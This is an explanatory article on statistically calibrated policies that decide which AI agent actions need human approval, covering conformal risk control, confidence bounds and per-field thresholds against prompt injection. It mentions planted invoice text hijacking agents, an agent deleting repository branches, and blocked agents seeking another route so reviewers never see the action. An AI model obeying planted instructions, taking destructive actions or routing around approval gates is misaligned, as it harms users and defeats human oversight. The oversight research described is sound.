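# Calibrated escalation policies: deciding which agent actions need human approval

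## What an escalation policy decides and what it can be built from

An escalation policy determines whether each action an AI agent proposes runs at once or waits for a person's approval. An agent is a language model connected to software that executes its requests, known as tool calls, to open a file, run a command, send a message or move money. Many operators write their escalation policies by hand, as lists of permitted and forbidden actions. Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which a classifier may decline to answer when its confidence is low, and have found ways to set the threshold for declining so that the error rate stays under a chosen limit. In 2026 several research groups applied these methods to agents, whose actions are in some ways much harder to handle than a classifier's answers.

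A small firm might ask an office agent to settle the month's supplier accounts. The agent proposes four actions: reading the folder of invoices, running the tests on the script that matches invoices to orders, paying one supplier €4,800, and deleting last quarter's exports to free disk space. Reading the invoices changes nothing, so the policy can usually allow it, although an invoice from outside may contain text planted to hijack the agent. The test run is routine, but it executes code, and a badly written test can write to a live database. The firm probably wants the payment made, but may never recover the money if the invoice is forged. Whether the deletion does harm depends on whether anyone kept a copy, and the command does not include that information. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has recorded mistakes of this kind in its internal log of agent misbehaviour, including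 the deletion of remote branches of a code repository.

The policy has to decide each of these cases beforehand, based on the proposed action and its context. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) points out that for every tool call, letting the action run is as much a decision as stopping it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as handing the decision to a higher authority and suspending the agent until an answer comes. That authority can be another program, but for human oversight, the relevant cases are those where it is a person. The escalation rate is the share of proposed actions that go to a person.

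### Four ways of deciding

The simplest policy is to ask every time, or nearly so. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally stopped for approval at every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but concedes that it keeps users from starting a large task and walking away. The office agent would stop at least for the payment and the deletion, and wait for an answer each time. This policy ensures that a person sees each action before it runs, but it doesn't ensure that harmful actions are stopped, because people approve some of those too. Its protection against harm depends on the catch rate, written d, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops when asked to approve them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of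 those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure does not by itself prove carelessness. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* nevertheless lists the review of every action as an anti-pattern, on the ground that it produces rubber-stamp approvals.

Fixed rules sort actions by type, or by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard through which agents reach outside tools, lets a tool's maker label whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeated call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A client program can then skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. A tool without labels counts as the worst case on all four.

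Guidance that ranks approvals by risk tier works in much the same way. In the baseline that AWS recommends, read-only operations run without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or a separate channel. If no reviewer responds in time, the usual fallback is to block the operation. Under a companion page, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, low-risk, reversible actions run without approval, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A harmless, reversible edit therefore needs a reviewer under one page but not the other, so readers have to decide for themselves whether to require approval for it. Stanford University grades whole systems instead of single actions, and classes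 a system as high-risk if it can take actions that are irreversible or hard to reverse.

A fixed rule gives certainty about the classes of action it names. If payments are on the approval list and the enforcing software works, no payment runs without a person's approval. AWS wants deterministic logic to make the final decision because an attacker who can plant text in front of a language model may get it to mark a request as low-risk. But the certainty depends on sorting actions into the right classes. A dishonest tool maker can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, which is why the Model Context Protocol instructs clients to distrust labels from unknown sources. A tool's danger also depends on what else the agent can do. An email search is harmless alone, but an attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages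 out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. Finally, a firm whose rule allows all reads and test runs doesn't know how often they do harm, which is the gap that statistical methods address.

Some products instead have a second model judge each action in context. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules first, allows most reads and ordinary edits in the working folder, and has a classifier review the rest. When OpenAI's Codex agent asks to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it normally works, a separate agent assesses the request, considering the user's intent and the likely impact. Such a reviewer can distinguish deleting scratch files from deleting the only copy of a file, if the context shows the difference. If an action is blocked, the agent may look for another route before asking a person, so a person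 may never see the blocked action. This approach is meant to improve judgement and reduce interruptions, but Anthropic states that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

The remaining way is to use a score with a statistically chosen threshold. A model gives each proposed action a risk score, s, which is higher when harm looks more likely, and the policy escalates every action whose score exceeds a threshold, τ. The operator sets τ using a calibration set of n past actions, each with a score and a label that records whether it was harmful, and a risk target, α, the highest rate of harm the operator will accept. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. It trains a model to score each step between 0 and 1 and sets the threshold by conformal risk control, a method that keeps the expected loss on the next case at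 or below α. A step that scores above the threshold goes to another model, which recommends asking the user, thinking again or giving up.

This is the only one of the four approaches that gives a numerical guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the past actions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as one that is equally likely to appear in any order. The assumption holds if the actions are independent draws from one unchanging source, but it very likely fails if the firm connects a new payment tool partway through the sequence.

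In practice, policies mix these approaches. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules for refusal, then rules for automatic approval, and sends whatever is left to a person. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if it appears on a list of irreversible actions, or if it costs more than a set limit. Under that rule, the €4,800 payment would wait for a person however high its estimated chance of success.

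### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because two communities use it for different properties.

In machine learning, "calibrated" usually describes probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) defines calibration as predicting probabilities that match the true likelihood of being correct, and finds that modern networks do this poorly. If a calibrated model gives each of many actions a 20% chance of harm, about 20% of them do harm. An operator with such probabilities could set a threshold from costs alone. If a human check costs €2 and a mistake costs €200, asking is cheaper whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%, assuming the person gets it right. *Act or Escalate?* derives its threshold from these two costs, but the calculation goes wrong if the agent's estimates are biased.

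The other meaning concerns the threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, sets a threshold on held-out data so that the risk among the outputs a model releases stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the draw of the calibration set, so at δ = 0.1, at most one calibration set in ten gives a threshold whose risk exceeds α. (The guarantee in *CORA* has no δ, because it bounds an average over calibration sets.) Kotte tested six open-weight language models on tasks such as picking names out of text and answering factual questions, and found average confidence of 74–97% where the actual risk ran from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. Those confidences are unreliable as probabilities, but they can still be used to set a valid threshold, because the procedure uses them only to rank cases and takes the error rate from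 labelled cases. If no threshold passes the test, the procedure certifies none. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) likewise proves a guarantee for delegation without assuming that the scores measure quality reliably.

Neither property implies the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated in the probability sense by assigning every case the average. If 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, a model that assigns 2% to every action meets the definition exactly, but it rates the invoice folder as dangerous as the payment. A threshold on that score can only run everything or escalate everything, and with a target of 1% it has to escalate everything. The guarantee then holds, but the agent is useless. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) makes the same point, observing that a rule that sends every case to a human may be safe without being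 useful. A poor score wastes reviewers' time but does not break the bound.

### Two harm rates

A guarantee of "at most 1% harm" also needs a denominator. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. The policy lets 200 run without review, and 10 of those do harm. It sends the other 800 to a person. Of these, 90 would do harm if they ran, and the reviewer stops 72 of them.

| Quantity | Count | Value |
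|---|---|---|
| Base harm rate (μ), the share of all proposed actions that would cause harm if run | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Escalation rate | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Executed-harm rate, the share of all proposed actions that run unreviewed and cause harm | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Harm rate among executed actions, the share of unreviewed actions that cause harm | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Catch rate (d) | 72 of 90 | 80% |

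The same ten accidents are 1% of all actions and 5% of the actions that ran unreviewed. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the executed-harm rate "generalized risk" and the harm rate among executed actions "selective risk". Generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by the share of actions that run unreviewed, here 5% × 20% = 1%. An operator forecasting the month's unreviewed accidents needs the 1%, while a user wondering whether an action the agent just took on its own was a mistake needs the 5%.

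The two rates are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, yet they explain a target of 0.01 as ensuring that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". In the example above, the proven bound would hold at 1% even though one in twenty autonomous actions was harmful.

A policy can also get a low executed-harm rate just by escalating a lot. If the policy had picked its 200 unreviewed actions at random, about 20 would have been harmful, for an executed-harm rate of 2%. Most of the drop from the base rate of 10% to 1% therefore comes from sending 80% of the work to people, and only the drop from 2% to 1% comes from choosing well. The harm rate among executed actions does not have this defect, but it is harder to bound because it is a ratio with a random denominator, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive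 Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains. A system can also trivially meet a target for that rate by accepting very few actions. Neither rate includes the harmful actions that the reviewer approved, and in this example there are 18 of those, compared with ten that ran unreviewed.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof can establish that a stated harm rate stays under α, however bad the score is, if the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable. It can't establish whether the firm's invoices next month will resemble last month's. A proof can also establish how much data such a guarantee requires. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a classical rule that after n independent trials of a fixed policy without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% therefore takes about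 300 actions without a violation, and a claim of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000.

Experiments can test how well a score separates harmful actions from harmless ones and how often reviewers catch a planted danger, because the researchers know the right answers in advance. The measured rates depend on the mix of harmful and harmless tasks the researchers chose. The benchmark that Feng and colleagues built has 150 of each, which is very different from the mix in ordinary phone use. A comparison between two policies may therefore carry over to real use even though the measured harm rate does not.

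Records from deployed systems are the only good source for base harm rates, escalation rates and the habits of real reviewers. But these records lack labels, so a log can show that users approved 97% of prompts without showing which approvals were mistakes. Accidents that nobody noticed don't appear in the log.

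## How a threshold comes to carry a guaranteed bound

The guarantees come from research on classifiers that can decline to answer and on predictors that output a set of possible answers. In 2021 and 2022, a group of statisticians around Anastasios Angelopoulos and Stephen Bates drew on both to develop general methods for setting a threshold from labelled data. These methods need only a score and a label for each past case, so they apply to agents with little change.

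### Classifiers that decline to answer

Research on classifiers with a reject option goes back to papers by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970, which assume that the probabilities are fully known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied what a learner can achieve from examples alone. They describe a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases a classifier answers, and its average loss on those cases. For an agent, this loss is the harm rate among executed actions.

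El-Yaniv and Wiener focus on the extreme case of a classifier that never errs on the cases it answers. Suppose that some rule in a known, finite collection labels every case correctly. The classifier can then avoid mistakes by answering only where all the rules that fit its training data agree, and the share of cases it rejects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training cases. With an infinite collection, that share may not shrink. Even for linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero errors has to reject everything. An operator who insists on zero harm may likewise end up reviewing every action, and the methods below use a small positive target instead.

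Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption that a perfect rule exists. They searched for a confidence threshold above which a trained network's error rate would stay under a target. Their algorithm tries about log₂ m thresholds on m labelled cases, computes an upper limit on the error rate at each, and divides the failure probability δ among them. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where their network misclassified about 6.5% of images. With roughly 5,000 labelled images and δ = 0.001, the algorithm guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% while classifying 78% of the images. On images held back for checking, the error rate was 0.92%.

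### The rank argument in conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators, including Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik, developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces the method's roots to Vovk's student years under the probabilist Andrei Kolmogorov. The method outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. It starts from a nonconformity measure, which measures how different a new example is from old ones, according to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007).

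The guarantee comes from ranking examples by nonconformity. If 499 old examples and one new one are exchangeable, the new example is equally likely to take any of the 500 ranks, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 5 in 500, or 1%, chance of being among the five highest, regardless of how the data are distributed or how crude the nonconformity measure is. A prediction set that excludes only answers that would rank in the top five omits the correct answer at most 1% of the time.

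### Conformal risk control for actions

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended this argument from missed answers to any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. For an agent that sends actions scoring above a threshold τ to a person, the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and its score is at most τ, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is the executed-harm rate. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of the same form for a gate on a language model's answers, counting only cases where the gate acted and the answer was bad.

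The operator fixes a grid of possible thresholds in advance and takes the largest τ that satisfies

(harmful calibration actions with a score of at most τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no τ satisfies the condition, the policy escalates everything. With n = 499 and α = 1%, the count plus one can be at most 5, so at most four harmful calibration actions may pass. Suppose the lowest-scoring harmful actions have scores of 0.12, 0.19, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.34. On a grid with steps of 0.01, τ is 0.33, because 0.34 would let the fifth one through. The grid ensures that there is a largest τ that satisfies the condition. Without it, one could always move τ a little closer to 0.34. Running only actions that score strictly below τ also solves this problem.

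The proof that the expected loss is at most α imagines an observer who can see the label of the next action as well:

1. This observer has 500 labelled actions and picks the largest threshold at which at most 1% of them, so at most five, are both harmful and let through. Call it τ*. It depends only on which 500 actions are in the collection and not on their order.
2. Under exchangeability, the next action is equally likely to be any of the 500. The chance that it is one of the five or fewer harmful actions that pass at τ* is therefore at most 5/500, or 1%.
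3. The operator doesn't know the next action's label, and the "+ 1" in the rule assumes the worst, that the action is harmful and passes. Any threshold that meets the operator's condition therefore meets the observer's condition too, so τ is never larger than τ*.
4. The loss never falls as the threshold rises. The expected loss at τ is therefore no higher than the expected loss at τ*, which is at most 1%.

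The second step of the proof uses exchangeability, and the fourth uses the one-directional loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, recasts the proof in terms of stability, meaning that the risk changes little when one case enters or leaves the calibration set. A one-directional loss makes the rule stable, which gives the bound. The proof also requires the scoring model to stay fixed. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) therefore assumes exchangeability conditional on the model's training data. An operator who trains the risk score on the calibration actions breaks this condition, because the score will probably fit those actions better than the next one.

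The "+ 1" also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even if no harmful action passes, the left side of the condition is 1/(n + 1). For a target of 1%, this means that with fewer than 99 cases, no threshold that lets anything through can meet the condition, however good the score. For a target of 0.01%, the minimum is 9,999 cases. These minimums count all labelled actions, including harmless ones.

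### From an average to a single calibration set

The guarantee of conformal risk control holds on average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, a little under half of the splits exceeded 10%, though some of the spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

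For the agent with 499 calibration actions, the binomial distribution implies that about 44% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true executed-harm rate is above 1%, assuming continuous scores, a finely spaced grid of thresholds and a base harm rate above 1%. If the base rate is at least 2%, about one set in twenty gives a rate above 1.8%. The average over all sets is still 1% or less. But a firm usually calibrates once and then runs the agent on that threshold for months, so it has reason to want a guarantee for that particular threshold.

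*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that keeps the true risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For each threshold, the procedure computes an upper confidence bound, which falls below the true risk with probability at most δ. It then picks the loosest threshold such that the bound is under α at that threshold and at every stricter one.

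The procedure checks many thresholds but needs no correction for this. The executed-harm rate can only rise with τ, so the procedure can go wrong only by choosing a threshold beyond the point where the true rate reaches α. To choose such a threshold, it must have found an upper bound below α at that point. That bound would be below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

The stronger guarantee allows fewer harmful calibration actions to pass. With 499 calibration actions, a 1% target and δ = 5%, the procedure allows one, while conformal risk control allows four.

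### How large a margin to add for luck

An upper confidence bound is the harm rate seen in the calibration data plus a margin for chance. When each case is either harmful or harmless, the binomial distribution gives the tightest bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv recommend it, as do Bates and colleagues. The bound is the true harm rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability δ. If none of m cases is harmful, the bound b satisfies (1 − b)^m = δ. A bound of 1% at δ = 5% therefore requires 299 cases, close to the 300 given by the rule of thumb b ≈ 3/m. If one case is harmful, the same bound requires 473 cases.

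Harm often varies in degree, however. An operator may want to count a lost €4,800 as worse than a lost €5, with losses scaled between 0 and 1. The binomial formula does not cover losses like these, but three other bounds do.

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) states Hoeffding's 1963 inequality with a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). The margin depends only on δ and the number of cases, n, and halving it at a fixed δ takes four times as much data. It is the same whether the losses are all zero or scattered over the whole range, so it is much wider than necessary when harm is rare.

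The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance V of the observed losses. Maurer and Pontil prove it with a margin of √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)). When the losses hardly vary, the first term is close to zero and the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. But the second term is large in small samples. Kotte calculates that at δ = 0.1 the bound can be tighter than his version of Hoeffding's bound only with about 35 or more cases.

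Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive a third bound from an imaginary game. To test whether the harm rate could be 1% or more, a statistician starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the rate is lower. A stake of κ times current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + κ(0.01 − r), where r is the loss on the next case. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, and if it is higher, the statistician loses on average. Either way, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a statistician whose wealth reaches 20 can therefore rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. This holds throughout the game, so the method also suits an agent under continuous monitoring.

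At the highest stake the game allows, each harmless case multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99, so the wealth passes 20 after 299 of them. The betting bound then matches the binomial one. But at that stake a single harmful action reduces the wealth to zero, so practical versions use smaller stakes and adjust them as results come in. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds are special cases of this betting framework.

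For a 1% target at 95% confidence, the formulas require very different numbers of cases even when none of the cases is harmful:

| Bound | Cases needed if none is harmful |
|---|---|
| Binomial (harmful or harmless only) | 299 |
| Betting, highest possible stake | 299 |
| Betting, stakes capped at κ = 0.5 as in Kotte's version | about 600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 862 |
| Hoeffding, simple form | 14,979 |

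Hoeffding's original paper also contains a tighter form, which gives 299 in this special case. The gaps between the bounds change when the data include some harm, but the order was the same at risk targets below 20% in Kotte's tests of language models that may withhold an answer. At those targets, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80. At looser targets, the Hoeffding bound sometimes did better than the Bernstein bound.

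Bates and colleagues simulated a million calibration sets for each of several loss distributions and recommend the betting bound for graded losses. They also found that the textbook normal approximation can fail to give the promised confidence when the true rate is small and the sample isn't large, which makes it a poor choice for an operator concerned with rare harm. They estimate that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. These figures exceed the bare minimums because they are chosen to keep the upper bound within about 10% of the true risk, so that the policy doesn't escalate much more than it has to.

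### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The procedures so far bound the executed-harm rate, which can only rise as the threshold rises, but the harm rate among executed actions can also fall. A strict threshold might let through ten calibration actions, one of them harmful, for a rate of 10%. A looser one might let through 300, still with only one harmful, for a rate of 0.3%. The fourth step of the earlier proof therefore fails for this rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues show by example that conformal risk control can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold rises.

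*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by testing, for each threshold τ, the hypothesis that the harm rate among executed actions exceeds α. The operator counts the harmful actions among the calibration actions that score at most τ, then computes the probability of a count that low or lower if the harm rate were α. If this probability, the p-value, is at most δ, the threshold passes.

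Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With a grid of 1,000 thresholds and δ = 5%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. For a 1% target, that requires 986 executed cases without harm, compared with 299 for a single test at 5%.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this problem. The operator chooses the order before looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each threshold at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The last threshold to pass becomes τ. If the first test fails, the procedure certifies nothing. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the harm rate rises and falls along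 the order.

The starting threshold therefore matters a great deal. A very strict threshold may let only 20 calibration actions through. Even if all 20 are harmless, the p-value for a 1% target is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the procedure would stop and escalate everything, although a looser threshold might have passed easily. For this target and δ = 5%, it makes sense to start at a threshold that lets through well over 299 calibration actions. The operator can choose it using the scores of other logged actions, which need no labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points if the operator divides δ among them.

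The 299 cases must all be actions that the policy would have run without review. If a fifth of the agent's actions fall under the threshold, the operator has to label about 1,500 actions to get them. For a target of 0.01%, the operator needs 29,956 executed cases, none of them harmful, which means labelling about 150,000 actions at the same escalation rate.

Some recent papers aim for an average guarantee on this rate as well, which would require less of the data. Angelopoulos bounds the average rate by α plus a correction that depends on how far removing one calibration case moves the chosen threshold. The correction should be small when the score ranks cases reasonably well, and he suggests estimating it by resampling the data. That estimate is uncertain, so the resulting bound is less firm than a test at level δ. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves guarantees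 for a grid of thresholds, but they are useful only if the calibration set is large relative to the grid.

### What each guarantee averages over

The three procedures provide different guarantees even when an operator sets the same 1% target for each. The minimums below use δ = 5% where δ applies.

| | Conformal risk control | Risk-controlling prediction sets | Learn then Test, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
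| Rate it bounds here | Executed-harm rate | Executed-harm rate | Harm rate among executed actions |
| What the probability covers | The calibration set and the next action together | The calibration set | The calibration set |
| Assumption about the data | Exchangeable | Independent draws from one distribution | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Fewest cases for a 1% target | 99 actions | 299 actions | 299 executed actions |

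Angelopoulos and colleagues state in their textbook that the expectation in conformal risk control is taken over both the calibration data and the test point. If many firms each draw their own calibration set, set a threshold and run one more action, at most 1% of those actions across all firms will run unreviewed and do harm. The same bound applies to each of the next 1,000 actions at every firm if they are all exchangeable with the calibration set, so the expected number of unreviewed accidents, averaged across firms, is at most ten. But all 1,000 actions at a firm share one threshold, so a firm with an unlucky calibration set can expect more than ten accidents in every such batch. The guarantee still holds because firms with luckier calibration sets can expect fewer.

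With risk-controlling prediction sets, at least 95% of the firms get a threshold whose long-run executed-harm rate is at most 1%. The guarantee doesn't limit the rate for the remaining firms, and a firm cannot tell from its calibration data which group it is in. With Learn then Test, at most 5% of the firms certify a threshold at which more than 1% of the unreviewed actions do harm. Firms that certify no threshold count as successes, since their agents run nothing without review.

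All three guarantees are still averages over future actions. A certified rate of 1% doesn't mean that a particular €4,800 payment scoring below the threshold has a 1% probability of being fraudulent.

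## What the bound leaves open: rare harms, mixed stakes and long tasks

An operator can bring an agent's average harm rate under almost any limit by escalating enough actions. How many must be escalated depends on how often the agent's actions would do harm without escalation and how well the score ranks them. Even when the average stays under the limit, harm may be concentrated in one type of action, in long tasks or in a few very severe accidents.

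### The least that a policy must escalate

If the base harm rate μ is above the target α, every policy has to escalate something. Kotte proves a minimum that holds for any method, even one that knows in advance which actions are harmful. Let p be the share of actions that run without review. If the harm rate among them is at most α, they contribute at most αp to the base harm rate. The escalated actions make up a share of 1 − p, and they contribute at most 1 − p, which happens only if all of them are harmful. Therefore

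μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In one of Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters picked names out of news text with an error rate of 24%. Any method that lowers this to 10% must withhold at least 15.6% of the outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, that means withholding 156 of the 240 faulty ones, which leaves 84 errors among 844. The minimum is much lower when harm is rare. An agent with a base harm rate of 2% and a target of 0.5% must escalate at least 1.5% of its actions, or 151 out of 10,000.

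But a policy reaches this minimum only if all 151 escalated actions are harmful, which requires a nearly perfect score. Suppose a cruder score places 170 of the 200 harmful actions among the 4,000 it ranks riskiest, and escalating fewer would miss the target. Escalating those 4,000 leaves 30 harmful actions among the other 6,000, which is exactly 0.5%. Reviewers then see 4,000 actions instead of 151, and 3,830 of them are harmless.

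Kotte splits the escalation above the minimum into a part that comes from how the losses are spread and a part that comes from poor ranking. When each action is either harmful or harmless, the first part is zero, so the excess comes entirely from poor ranking, apart from the margin that allows for chance variation in the calibration set.

The combinations that Kotte could certify were a small part of the 716 he tried, with targets between 5% and 20%:

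| Bound | All 716 combinations | 88 with low variance of losses | 628 with high variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

The base rate mattered much more than the choice of bound. On seven of the eight datasets, the average error rate was between 33% and 80%, far above the targets. On the eighth, where the models extracted structured data from documents, it was 3.3%, usually below the target before any abstention. An agent that does harm in 2% of its actions would count as low-variance in this table, but it is not an easy case, because its operator wants to cut the rate to 0.5%, a tenth of the lowest target Kotte tried.

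### Harm concentrated in rare fields

A payment instruction contains an account number, an amount and perhaps a message to the supplier. Text hidden in an invoice may legitimately affect the message but should never change the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of covering all such fields with one risk budget. It counts a field as violated if untrusted text changes it against the user's intent and the policy allows the change.

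Suppose recipient fields make up a share q of all fields. They contribute q times their own violation rate to the overall rate, so an overall limit of α guarantees only that the rate among recipient fields is at most α/q. In the benchmark runs that Rahman and colleagues used, q was about 12%, so a 1% overall limit would allow violations in about 8% of recipient fields if all the violations fell there.

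An operator who sees only overall harm can't rule this out. Rahman and colleagues construct two situations with the same scores and the same overall harm. In one, all the violations are in message text, and in the other they are all in recipient fields. A policy based on the overall figures behaves the same way in both, so to guarantee a 1% limit for recipients it has to keep the overall rate below 0.12%, even when no recipient is ever attacked.

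As a remedy, they apply conformal risk control separately to each role a field can play, such as recipient, credential, command or message content. Each role has its own calibration set, risk target and threshold. If a field scores above the threshold for its role, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise blocks the call or asks a person.

The team tested this on recorded runs of six language models from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On InjecAgent, a policy with a 10% overall budget had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked recipient field. On AgentDojo, with a 1% budget for recipients, the per-role method kept average violations between 0.0% and 0.3% across the six models. Single-threshold policies either exceeded the budget, in one case with 21.2% violations,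 or completed almost no tasks with at least one model.

Agents also completed few tasks under the per-role method. At the 1% budget, they finished between 9.4% and 14.9% when the system rejected every flagged call. Those figures come from a score computed with access to the attacker's text, which no real operator has. With a realistic score, the average was 9.9%, compared with 35.1% for agents with no defence. Restoring trusted values instead of rejecting calls raised the average to 25.2%. Rahman and colleagues estimated these rates from recorded runs without letting agents try again after a block, so a live agent might do better or worse.

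Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were too rare to certify on their own. Each calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, and even 22 fields support no target below 1/23, or 4.3%. All six models together supplied about 91, while a 1% limit with 95% confidence requires about 300. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with recipients and commands. The pooled group met a 1% target, and they observed no credential violations, but a limit on the pool does not guarantee the same limit for credentials. If credentials were 5% of the pool, a 1% limit for the pool would permit violations in up to 20% of them.

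The same approach works for whole actions, with separate thresholds for payments, deletions and messages. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves exact guarantees for groups of cases, including overlapping ones, and identifies the amount of calibration data per group as a basic limit. With a 1% target, each group needs its own 99 labelled cases. A firm whose agent makes 20 payments a month would need five months to collect them, and the agent or its tools may well change in that time.

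Even with separate thresholds, a policy can meet its target without stopping any harm if harm is rarer than the target. For example, if fraudsters tamper with 0.5% of a firm's invoices, a policy that pays every invoice meets a 1% target. In the AgentDojo runs, attackers had targeted between 85% and 94% of recipient fields, far more than in ordinary use.

An operator can instead limit the share of harmful actions that run unreviewed. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes how to calibrate separately for each label, which here means using only the harmful cases. Rahman and colleagues note that such a limit does not depend on how common attacks are. But calibrating this way requires examples of harm. To let at most 5% of fraudulent payments through, the firm needs at least 19 known frauds, and at a fraud rate of 0.5% it would have to label about 3,800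 payments to find them. For a 1% limit, it would need at least 99 frauds and have to label about 19,800 payments.

### Why no method can bound every case

We cannot avoid these problems by shrinking the groups until each action has its own guarantee, because such guarantees are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Vovk proved this for prediction sets, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and the argument carries over to escalation.

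Suppose a policy guarantees that every individual action has at most a 1% chance of running unreviewed and doing harm. The €4,800 payment to a supplier has a combination of details that has never occurred before. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that all payments almost identical to this one are fraudulent. Such payments are so rare that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them in either world, so the operator sees the same data and adopts the same policy in both.

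In the altered world the payment is certain to do harm, so under the promise the policy can run it at most 1% of the time. The policy can't distinguish the two worlds, so it can run the payment only about 1% of the time in the real world too, even if the payment is perfectly safe. The same reasoning applies to nearly every other action, so a policy that keeps the promise has to escalate about 99% of actions.

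Vovk shows that a classification method with this kind of guarantee must, for almost any new case, include each possible label, including "harmful", in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. Lei and Wasserman show that for numerical predictions, the intervals become infinitely long.

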